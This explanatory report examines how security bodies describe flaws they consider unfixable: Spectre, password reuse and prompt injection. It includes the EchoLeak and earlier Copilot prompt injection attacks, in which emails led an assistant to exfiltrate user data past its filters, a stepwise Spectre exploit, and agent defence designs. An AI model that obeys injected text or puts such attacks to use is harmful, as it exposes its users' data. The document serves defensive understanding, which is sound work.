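# How security agencies and vendors publicly describe risks they consider permanently unfixable

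## What it means to call a security flaw unfixable

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer product that an attacker can exploit. Customers remove most vulnerabilities by installing a patch, which is a correction from the product's maker. A few are unfixable flaws, which cyber agencies, computer emergency response teams or vendors (the companies that make and sell the products) announce without expecting anyone ever to remove them from the affected systems. This definition depends on what the announcing body expects, so one body may call a weakness unfixable while another does not.

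Three such flaws have drawn public attention for years. Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, lets an attacker read secrets from a computer's memory by exploiting a technique that processors use to save time. Password reuse lets a thief who has one website's passwords log in to accounts on other sites. Prompt injection, a term from 2022, lets anyone who can put text in front of an AI language model give the model instructions. In each case, somebody had to decide how to tell the public that the problem was permanent. Telling them may not help, because a warning about a permanent danger, unlike an instruction to install an update, may leave customers unsure what to do next.

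### The normal life of a vulnerability

*Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the usual handling of a flaw into six phases. In the first two, a researcher discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. In the third, analysts check that the report is accurate and rank it against other waiting reports. The vendor then develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. Next, the vendor, finder and coordinator publish advisories, which are public notices that describe the flaw and how to respond to it. Finally, the people who run the affected systems apply the remedy. The last three phases make little sense without a remedy, since there would be nothing to develop, announce alongside the flaw or install.

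The flaw usually gets a CVE, a public identifier such as CVE-2017-5753, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign these identifiers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the authority closest to the product the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists.

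Under the same rules, authorities should assign a CVE number whether or not a fix is available, so an unfixable flaw can have one. But two weaknesses get separate numbers only if a vendor could fix them separately, and if that is unclear, they share one. A whole class of weakness with no fix does not fit easily into this scheme, and its members tend to be listed one at a time, as researchers find particular variants or affected products. Under another rule, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, so where vendors use filters to contain a flaw, a new way around the filter may not get a number.

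The flaw then receives a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10, based on facts such as whether an attacker can work over a network or whether a victim has to click. CVSS belongs to FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports response teams. In version 3, medium scores start at 4.0, high scores at 7.0 and critical scores at 9.0. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", because it rates the flaw itself, and the danger to any one organisation also depends on many other factors.

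CVSS versions before 4.0 also had an entry for what remedy was available. CERT/CC's *Remediation Level* lists the choices as official fix, temporary fix, workaround and unavailable, none of which suits a flaw that vendors can mitigate but never remove. CERT/CC's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), its note on the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, has the entry "official fix", which by definition means a complete vendor solution. Yet the note also advises buyers of new machines to consider how long the vulnerability will last in the hardware on sale. The entry may be there because one score had to cover both flaws. Version 4.0 dropped the remedy entry, according to INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, so a score under the latest version no longer records whether a fix exists.

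*The Patch Factory*, a one-page chart of the whole process by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has the same slant. It says vulnerabilities become public "usually at the same time as a software update to fix the issue", and acknowledges in brackets, under countermeasures, that "Not everything can or will be patched".

### Fix, mitigation and residual risk

A fix removes a weakness, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes an attack less likely or less harmful. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the chosen mitigations are in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term in almost the same words in its glossary.

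People who work in security routinely use "mitigate" and "fix" interchangeably. In its note on Spectre, CERT/CC writes that the available updates "mitigate" the attacks and, a sentence later, calls them "software fixes". The difference matters because a system's owner only has to install a patch once, but with residual risk the owner has to judge whether the system is still worth running, and judge again whenever it is put to a new use or attackers get better.

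Official practice treats mitigation as a stopgap. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* has a passage headed "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix", which concerns vendors who cannot produce a fix in time rather than flaws that can never be fixed. It says mitigation advice "should at best be treated as a temporary solution", but an unfixable flaw will never have any other solution.

### Four reasons for saying "never"

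An agency or vendor may call a flaw unfixable because nobody can change the units already sold. Vendors can update software after a sale, but not the circuitry of a chip. If the next generation of the product doesn't have the flaw, the problem ends when the old units go out of use.

Sometimes the only way to remove a flaw is to remove the feature that makes the product worth having. Saying the flaw "cannot be fixed" is then a judgement that the feature is worth the risk, and a buyer with a great deal to lose might judge differently.

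The cause of a flaw may also lie in human behaviour. The vendor then has no faulty code to correct, and every product involved may be working as designed. Advice can change the behaviour a little, but a redesign that no longer depends on it can reduce the risk more.

The last reason for calling a flaw unfixable is that nobody knows how to fix it. The label then describes the current state of research, and a discovery could overturn it unless someone can prove that no fix exists. Some researchers do make that claim, with varying success.

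These reasons call for different responses. Depending on the reason, an owner might wait for new hardware, accept a slower but safer setting, change the login system, or keep the product away from anything valuable until someone learns more. If an agency or vendor says only that a flaw will persist, readers have to guess which reason applies.

### How a Spectre-class flaw leaks data

A processor is much faster than the memory it reads from. While it waits for a value, it guesses which way the program will go and keeps working, a technique called speculative execution. If the guess is right, this saves time. If not, the processor discards the results, and *Spectre Attacks* (2018), the original paper on the flaw, explains that it has lost little more time than if it had sat idle. But the data it fetched on the wrong guess stays in the cache, a small store of fast memory, and a program can find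 out what is in the cache because cached data arrives sooner.

Both *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) and *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences, work through an example in which a program checks that a number x is a valid position in a list before it looks up entry x.

1. The attacker makes the program run many times with valid values of x, until the processor expects the check to succeed.
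2. The attacker supplies an x far outside the list, chosen so that "entry x" is really a secret stored elsewhere in memory.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed and reads the secret, y.
4. Still on the same guess, it looks up position y × 4096 in a second list, which brings that position into the cache.
5. The check fails, and the processor discards y.
6. The attacker times how long different positions in the second list take to read. The fast one gives away y.

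If y is a single byte, the attacker has only 256 positions to try before repeating the procedure for the next byte. The 2021 analysis of type confusion describes the tricked code as a "confused deputy", a program that someone without its privileges has fooled into using them.

Two of the four reasons apply here. Nobody can rebuild the processors already in use, and CERT/CC wrote in 2018 that replacing them was "not practical". The problem would shrink as old machines were scrapped, but makers have kept building processors that use speculation because it is a large part of why modern processors are fast. *KLEESPECTRE* (2019), which presents a tool for finding such leaks in software, calls speculation "indispensable". New variants have also kept appearing. By May 2018 CERT/CC had published a second note, *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to cache side-channel attacks*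 (2018), to cover two more.

### How password reuse opens other accounts

Exploiting reused passwords requires no clever engineering. Suppose a thief steals a small online shop's database of customer email addresses and passwords. The thief, or whoever buys the list, loads it into a program that tries each pair at banks, mail providers and streaming services. Most attempts fail, but some succeed because the customer used the same password in both places. This is called credential stuffing. Unlike guessing, it starts with passwords that are already correct for an account elsewhere.

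The bank in this story may have done nothing wrong. It stored its passwords properly and let in a visitor who typed the right one. The attack works because people have many more accounts than passwords they can remember, so they reuse them. The bank can make the attack harder by refusing passwords that appear in known leaks or by asking for a code from the customer's phone, but it cannot see or control which password the customer uses on the shop's website.

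For the same reason, password reuse fits poorly into the CVE system. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness "in a Product", but password reuse is a habit that spans two products, each of which may be sound. It therefore seems to get no CVE number or severity score, so agencies have to address it in general guidance. It is also the only one of the three flaws that a known redesign can remove. A passkey is a login credential based on a cryptographic key that a device or account holds, and it can't be reused across sites. Passkeys eliminate password reuse where they replace passwords altogether, but the risk remains where a password can still open the account.

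### How prompt injection hijacks an agent that reads email

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. An email agent might search an inbox, summarise messages and send replies, which requires it to read text written by strangers. The model receives that text and its owner's instructions as one stream, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C points out that nothing inside the model marks any part of the stream as instructions or as data. If a stranger's message contains something that looks like an instruction, the model may carry it out, with all the access its owner gave it. David C, like the Spectre researchers, describes this as a confused deputy.

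*EchoLeak* (2025) documents a full prompt injection attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. When Copilot processed the email, it followed the instructions, gathered sensitive data from the victim's session and wrote the data into the address of an image. Software then fetched the image automatically through a Microsoft service that the security settings trusted, which carried the data out without the victim clicking anything. The attack got past Microsoft's prompt injection filter and another safeguard that removed suspicious links. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025, and it became public as CVE-2025-32711 that June, with no sign that criminals had used it.

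Microsoft closed that hole. It had closed a similar one in the same product in July 2024, after a report that February. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link that the victim had to click. "The vendor fixed it" and "it cannot be fixed" can both be true, because Microsoft fixed each of these ways to get data out of the system, but the model could still treat a stranger's text as instructions.

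Prompt injection is considered unfixable mainly because nobody knows how to fix it. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, still called it an "unresolved problem". Another reason is that removing the flaw could make products less useful. David C relays a proposal that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would limit the harm an email agent could do, but it would also take away much of what people want one for. By August 2026, criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents, according to Underhill (2026) in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

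### Who speaks, and with what power

The NCSC, which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gives advice but has no general power to compel companies to act. Regulators enforce security law in the UK. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies of the US federal government but can only recommend action to everyone else, so its alert on the processor flaws, *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance*, uses the words "encourages" and "recommends". Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported new guidance from the agency as recently as December. The National Security Agency (NSA) can similarly direct the operators of US military and intelligence systems, and it publishes advice for others. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has the widest reach of the four because it can warn the public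 about a named product and has legal powers to supervise companies in important sectors.

CERT/CC is part of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, and has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. It cannot order anyone to act, so its influence depends on the trust of vendors and researchers. It is not wholly separate from government, and CISA sponsored its Spectre note. Standards bodies such as NIST, FIRST and the European institute ETSI write definitions and requirements that bind a company only when a law, contract or purchasing rule adopts them.

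Vendors differ from all of these because they usually know the product best, are often the only ones who could change it, and lose sales if customers heed a warning. Many also assign identifiers and severity scores to flaws in their own products. Their scores are not necessarily lenient. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 (critical), while the National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Separate scores from the database are becoming rarer. In April 2026, NIST (2026), which runs the database, announced that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organization that assigned the identifier had already supplied one. Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff could not keep up.

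## Technical arguments that a flaw cannot be fixed

The published arguments that a flaw can never be fixed each apply only to a limited case. The argument about processors covers software on 2019 chips, the one about passwords covers people who rely on memory, and the one about prompt injection covers defences inside the model. Much can still be done outside those limits, though this usually makes systems slower or less useful.

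### Processors: what software can and cannot hide

The fullest case that Spectre is permanent comes from Google engineers who had been defending V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Their paper, *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), begins by distinguishing a processor's architecture from its microarchitecture. The architecture is what the manual specifies, which includes the registers, the memory, and what each instruction does to them. The microarchitecture is the hardware that implements this specification, including the cache and the records the processor uses to make predictions.

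In their model, a function R maps each observable internal state μ to the architectural state σ it represents, so R(μ) = σ. Many internal states can represent the same architectural state. For example, a program's variables might hold the same values whether or not a certain address is in the cache. A processor is correct if its internal steps always lead to one of the internal states that represent the right σ, no matter which.

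A program can hide a bit, 0 or 1, in a processor's internal state while finishing in the same architectural state either way. A second piece of code that runs faster from one internal state than from the other can then recover the bit by timing itself. Any processor that runs faster in some internal states than in others has this problem, even if the chip has no defect. Caches are designed to create that difference in speed.

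An attacker can measure small timing differences even when the clock is deliberately made less precise, by repeating an operation until the differences add up to a full tick. For example, fetching a value from the fastest cache might take 3 cycles and from the next cache 12, a difference of 3 nanoseconds on a 3 GHz processor. The clocks that programming languages offer often tick only every 1,000 nanoseconds, but after about 334 repetitions the differences amount to a full tick. Mcilroy and colleagues state a more general lemma that if a clock never strays more than a fixed amount from the true count of steps, some finite number of repetitions will expose the difference.

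A designer could try to stop the repetition by having the processor switch an optimisation off after a few uses. The optimisation would then save only a fixed amount of time, which matters less the longer a program runs. The processor could instead delay the program by as much time as the optimisation saved, but that would cancel the speed gain. This part of the argument is hard to fault if an attacker has a clock and can repeat the measurement. Making the clock less precise slows the leak but does not stop it.

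The evidence that secrets end up in the internal state is empirical and does not come from the lemma. The engineers built working versions of what they call a universal read gadget, a procedure that passes all the safety checks of its programming language but can still return the bit stored at any address in a program's memory. They report that such a gadget is possible in most languages with a timer, on most processors then in use. Their attack code leaked more than 1,000 bytes a second in C++ and more than 10 in JavaScript with a coarse timer.

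How well software can respond depends on the variant. In variant 1, the processor wrongly predicts the result of a safety check and runs past it. Compilers can defend against this by adding arithmetic that turns a forbidden position in a list into position zero. The arithmetic involves no branch, so the processor has nothing to predict. Mcilroy and colleagues sketch a proof that, in their model, a more general version prevents a program from loading any location on a wrong prediction that it could not also load legitimately, provided that address zero holds no secret. Protecting lists alone slowed a standard JavaScript benchmark by 10%, and the general version slowed it by 19%. The cruder method of making the processor wait at every branch slowed it by a factor of 2.8.

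Variant 2 lets an attacker steer the processor's guess to almost any point in the code, including just after the protective arithmetic. The known software remedy, which avoids the vulnerable kind of jump, slowed the benchmark by a factor of 1.52 and relied on a quirk of Intel's chips. In variant 4, the processor reads a location before an earlier write to it has taken effect, so it uses an out-of-date value. Mcilroy and colleagues write that this variant "defeats everything we could think of". To contain it in software, they would have had to redesign part of their compiler and audit the rest of the system, with no assurance of catching every case.

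Software defences of this kind are also easy to remove by accident. The protective arithmetic does nothing when the processor guesses correctly, so it looks unnecessary to anyone tuning a program for speed. One V8 engineer added an optimisation that removed the defences this way.

The conclusion therefore applies to secrets that share a process with hostile code, on processors of that period. A process is a running program with its own private region of memory, and a read gadget can read only the memory of the process it runs in. Software can't protect a secret from hostile code in the same process, but it can put the two in different processes, as Chrome later did. The hardware then has to keep those processes apart, which it has sometimes failed to do. Variant 3, better known as Meltdown, let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory on some chips. On certain Intel chips, one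 process could influence the processor's guesses about another until an update stopped them sharing the records used to make those guesses. The Google team tested only attacks within a single process, so its results provide little evidence about how well hardware separates processes.

The other possible fix is new hardware. Mcilroy and colleagues called this a completely open design problem in 2019, and research since then has made progress for a limited class of programs. *ProSpeCT* (2023) describes processors that speculate but are proven secure for "constant-time" code, which programmers write so that neither its running time nor the addresses it uses depend on a secret. *Serberus* (2023) adds protection against Spectre to cryptographic code during compilation. These protections are valuable because leaks do the most damage in encryption software. However, most software is not constant-time,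 and rewriting a browser or a database that way would lose much of the speed that speculation provides.

### Passwords: a limit on memory

The argument about passwords uses only arithmetic. In *Password Portfolios and the Finite-Effort User* (2014), Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot examined how much effort it would take to follow the usual advice to use a strong, unique password on every site. They measured effort in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A random 40-bit password is one of about a trillion possibilities.

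Somebody with N accounts has to remember N passwords, and also which password belongs to which account. If each password has b bits, the total is

E = N × b + log₂(N!)

where N! is the number of ways to match N passwords to N accounts. Herley (2016), in *Pushing on String*, works this out for 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords. The passwords take 4,000 bits and the matching about 525, so the user must memorise more than 4,500 random bits. He prints the whole string of ones and zeros on a slide, and calls the task impossible.

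Reuse makes it manageable. If the user sorts the accounts into G groups and has one password for each group, the effort falls to roughly G × b + N × log₂(G). Someone with a fixed budget of memory has to choose between more passwords and stronger ones. Herley plots the trade-off for several budgets, one of them 550 bits. With 100 accounts, that budget gives these results:

| Different passwords | Accounts sharing each one | Bits per password | Possible passwords |
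|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 64 | about 10 billion billion |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | about 3.6 million |
| 20 | 5 | 6 | about 60 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | fewer than 2 |

The last row shows the official advice, which is never to reuse a password. Remembering which password goes with which account uses almost the entire budget and leaves less than one bit of randomness per password, so a user who followed the advice would have passwords that anyone could guess.

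The best row depends on the attacker. Herley estimates that a determined attacker who guesses through a site's login page might get a million tries at one account, while one who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords might get 100 trillion. Ten passwords of 22 bits would withstand the first attacker but not the second, and adding an eleventh would make them all too weak to withstand a million guesses. Five passwords would withstand both attackers, but each leak would then expose twenty accounts rather than ten. Herley also found that guessing against a stolen file had mattered for only 51.3 million of about 1.5 billion leaked passwords. If a site stores its passwords unscrambled, a thief can read even the strong ones. On those figures, ten passwords are probably a better choice than five for a user with 550 bits to allocate.

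Florencio and colleagues model the user's effort as well as the losses from attacks. A new password is worth learning only if the expected loss it prevents outweighs the effort of remembering it, which is often not the case for a forum account that holds nothing of value. According to Herley's summary, the best available strategy allows some password reuse and some weak passwords. A sensible person with a limited memory would therefore reuse passwords, and better education would not change that.

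The formula treats passwords as random bits, but people remember phrases and patterns more easily. It also assumes they must memorize which password goes with which site. They can avoid that by putting the site's name in the password, although a thief who sees one such password can then guess the others. Correcting these assumptions might change the figures by a large factor, but the gap between 550 and 4,500 bits is also large.

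The argument that password reuse can never be fixed also assumes that users have to remember their passwords, and it fails when they don't. A password manager, which is a program that stores passwords and fills them in, leaves the user with one strong master password to remember. A written list in a drawer works about as well against remote attackers. A passkey leaves nothing to remember. The model shows that people cannot keep unique passwords by memory alone, but it does not show that they will go on reusing passwords once they no longer have to remember them.

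### Prompt injection: the separation that SQL had

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older flaw for which engineers found a fix. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database, and in SQL injection, data that a user enters becomes part of the command. Suppose a website looks up a customer with the command `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '…'` and pastes whatever the visitor types between the quotation marks. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` ends the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer.

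The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the user's input. The database works out the command's structure before it receives the input, then treats the input as a value, whatever characters it contains. The input cannot change the command's structure, so no filter has to recognise malicious input. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, two other flaws in which data turns into instructions. In each case, engineers made progress by changing the system's structure rather than by getting better at detecting attacks.

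Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because SQL has a grammar, and a parser that can tell a command from a value. English has no such grammar, and a language model receives commands and data as a single stream of tokens (fragments of words). Developers can put tags around untrusted text, but the tags are also tokens, and an attacker can often type them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful practice but not a hard security boundary. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

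This is right about today's models, but it doesn't follow that no future model could do better. Computers store both programs and data as bytes in memory, and for decades that made buffer overflows possible. Chip makers later added a way to mark regions of memory as data that the processor must not run. This blocked one method of attack and attackers found others, but it showed that engineers can add a distinction between programs and data to a machine built without one.

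Researchers are attempting something similar with language models. One approach reserves tokens for the developer and trains the model to take instructions only from the part of the input that those tokens mark. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on hidden instructions in job applications, describes this kind of training as the best evidence so far that separating instructions from data works, but points out that a company renting access to someone else's model cannot retrain it. The evidence is also weaker than it once looked, because adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences that rely on the model or a filter.

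### A proof that training is not enough

In June 2026, Pant, Lohani and Kumar attempted a proof in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider any model that converts trusted instructions and untrusted text into numbers by the same method and processes them together. They ask whether the model's important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, can be made to depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. This would require the model to make the same decisions on s followed by u as on s followed by u′, where s is the developer's instruction and u and u′ are two versions of a message with the same meaning.

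The argument has three steps.

1. The model cannot always tell where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text produce internal states that overlap, even the best possible test makes errors at a rate of ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of states are distributed identically and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the test is wrong 5% of the time.
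2. Untrusted text affects the model's decisions, because a model that ignored it could not summarise an email.
3. There are endless ways to rewrite a message without changing its meaning, and training covers only some of them. Good behaviour on those cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. That conclusion is sound and useful, but they also call perfect prevention impossible, which their argument does not establish. A model might behave correctly on every input even if nobody can certify that it will.

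The property they chose also does not closely match the practical problem. It forbids decisions that change with the encoding of a message, but allows decisions that depend on its meaning. An agent that obeyed every stranger's instruction, however the stranger phrased it, would meet the definition. In their own experiment, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques they tried, although the wording of the refusals changed.

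The list of exceptions may be the most useful part. The theorem does not apply to a model that processes trusted and untrusted text separately and joins them only through a restricted channel, to a model whose internal structure prevents untrusted text from affecting certain decisions, or to a system in which a separate program decides which actions to allow. The last of these requires no new kind of model, and most of the practical work since 2025 has gone into it.

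### Building around a model that can be fooled

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can fool the model, and ask how to arrange the rest of the system so that this does little harm. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. They describe six arrangements that follow this rule to different degrees.

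| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Almost nothing, but the agent can only do what is on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly classified |
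| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the wording of the reply |

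When a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, plan-then-execute requires the model to set its steps before it opens the calendar. It will read today's entries, then email them to the boss's address. If a stranger's meeting invitation contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox somewhere else, the instructions have no effect because forwarding the inbox is not in the plan. However, the stranger can still use the invitation to put false information in the email to the boss.

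In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans actions. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text instead. It might extract an address from a message, and ordinary software then stores the address under a label such as $VAR. The planning model can order a report sent to $VAR, but it never sees what the label stands for, so it can't follow instructions hidden there.

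These guarantees hold however the attacker words the attack, but they limit the tasks the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent, which takes on any task and reads anything, can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models. Their ten case studies are mostly narrow products, such as a customer service chatbot or a tool for screening job applications.

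CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes the code-then-execute idea furthest. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. This check is ordinary software, so persuasion has no effect on it. For example, if an address came from a stranger's email and the policy forbids sending documents to such addresses, the interpreter blocks the action.

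AgentDojo, a standard test, gives agents everyday tasks in settings such as email and banking, and plants injections in the material they read. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, against 84% for the same kind of agent with no defence, and that no injection within its stated scope succeeded. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. If AgentDojo resembles the work people want done, a drop of seven percentage points in completed tasks seems a modest loss in exchange for a guarantee.

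CaMeL leaves a good deal out of scope, including preventing an injected document from producing a misleading summary. Its developers also found ways to leak data past it. In one, an attacker causes an error that occurs only if a secret has a certain value, and learns the value from whether the program stops. The interpreter controls explicit data flows but not what its own behaviour reveals, a weakness similar to the one Spectre exploits in processors.

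Many useful tasks, such as "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar," are harder to secure because they require an agent to act on what a stranger has written. CaMeL asks the user for approval in such cases, but people who have to approve things all day stop reading the requests. Narisetty and colleagues consider securing these tasks the deepest open problem in the field, and nobody has a general account of which of them can be made safe.

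Other systems make different compromises. FIDES tags data in a similar way, but its deployed version treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to tag it. Progent and FORGE check each action against written rules and can be added to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rebuild it. Progent's developers reported that it reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues tried Progent with a much smaller model, the success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to Progent succeeded no more often. However, the agent's task completion under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about fifteen times as many calls to the model. They tested only one weak model and one style of attack, so their results don't show how well Progent would withstand a skilled attacker.

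### What a 1% success rate means after 500 attempts

Without such a design, safety depends on how often attacks succeed, and even a low success rate becomes a high risk over many attempts. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of n attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 63% for 100 attempts and about 99% for 500, and an attacker can send 500 emails at almost no cost.

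Limiting the agent's access does not change these percentages, but it reduces the damage a successful attack can do. If the agent can make payments of up to £100,000 and the first successful attack takes the full amount, the expected loss over 100 attempts is about £63,400. With a limit of £500, the expected loss falls to about £317, although the chance that at least one attack succeeds is still 63%.

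Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks by the security firm Gray Swan on that model, made by the AI company Anthropic, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The gap was wider for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks on it through a graphical interface, without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th, a level that independent attempts would have reached by the eighth.

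The likely reason is that an average hides differences between situations. A rate of 1% could mean that every target fails once in a hundred attempts, or that one target in a hundred always fails and the other 99 never do. In the second case, an attacker gains nothing by retrying the same target. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so its overall rate depends heavily on where people use it.

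Attacks can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first. When thousands of companies run the same model, a text that works against one will probably work against many. Their risks then rise together, which is worse for an insurer or a regulator than the same number of unrelated incidents.

By the summer of 2026, attack success rates had fallen considerably. In March, Dziemian (2026) of Gray Swan had reported a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and some attempts succeeded against every model. A few months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test, 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts, down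 from 5.5% for its predecessor.

Zero out of 129 is an impressive result and evidence that training can achieve a good deal, but it does not show that the true rate is zero. If each scenario were an independent attempt, a model with a true rate of 1% would still get a perfect score about 27% of the time. More testing would narrow the range of plausible rates, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. Willison (2026) made this point in June about a trial in which some 6,000 attempts had failed. He accepted that training had made the attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system wherever an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method might succeed.

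## Public statements about processor flaws

Intel, AMD and Arm had known about Meltdown and Spectre since June 2017 and planned to announce them, with patches, on 9 January 2018. The news leaked, and they went public six days early. Art Manion, who co-wrote CERT/CC's note on the flaws, told a US Senate committee in July 2018 that CERT/CC had no part in the preparations (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). He and his colleagues at other agencies had a few hours to describe the flaws and decide whether to tell the public that they were permanent.

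### Intel's "operating as designed"

Intel issued its statement at 4:26 pm US Eastern time on 3 January. The company described "software analysis methods" that could gather sensitive data from devices "that are operating as designed". It also said it was incorrect to report that a "bug" or a "flaw" had caused the exploits and that they were unique to Intel products.

That sentence denies two claims. The claim that only Intel had the problem was wrong, since Spectre affected AMD and Arm chips too. Whether the chips had a flaw depends on the standard. Intel was more exact in its slides for analysts the same day, *Side Channel Analysis Security issue* (2018), which said that the problem did not come from "product errata" and that the processors were "operating to specification". An erratum is a documented departure from the behavior described in a chip's manual. Spectre involves none, so by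 that standard Intel was right. But most customers would probably call it a flaw if a chip let one program read another's passwords, even if the chip worked as its manual described.

Taken literally, "operating as designed" is also an admission that the problem would last, since an ordinary correction brings a product back into line with its design. Intel did not put it that way. The slides listed "future hardware" among the mitigations, but the public statement mentioned only software and firmware updates. (Firmware is the low-level software built into a device.)

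Intel (2018) announced that it was issuing updates that made systems "immune from both exploits", Meltdown and Spectre. The Register's *Woo-yay, Meltdown CPU fixes are here* strongly disputed this. The patches then available dealt with Meltdown and Spectre variant 2, but variant 1 required software makers to rebuild their programs with new protections. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers who discovered Spectre, told The Register that he knew of no effective countermeasure to its root cause "short of hardware redesign". Three weeks later, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told analysts that chips with "silicon-based changes" to address both threats would reach the market later that year, as Dark Reading's *Intel CEO Promises Chips That Fix Spectre & Meltdown Flaws* (2018) reported. This promise is hard to reconcile with Intel's claim of immunity, although new hardware could also recover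 some of the speed lost to the updates.

AMD was franker about whether the risk could be eliminated, but less accurate about its own exposure. In its first statement, reproduced on 4 January in TechPowerUp's *AMD Updates on AMD Processor Security Status* (2018), AMD called total protection from all possible attacks "an elusive goal". It also put its risk from one of the two Spectre variants at "near zero", but on 11 January it acknowledged that its chips were susceptible to both, according to Fortune's *AMD Chips Vulnerable to Both Variants of Spectre Security Flaw* (2018).

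### CERT/CC recommends new processors, then withdraws the advice

CERT/CC published its note on the evening of 3 January, US time. US-CERT's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2018), a government notice sent at 10:15 pm Eastern that day, already directed readers to it. The surviving copy of the CERT/CC note gives 4 January as the release date, probably because CERT/CC keeps its dates in UTC, which is five hours ahead of Eastern time.

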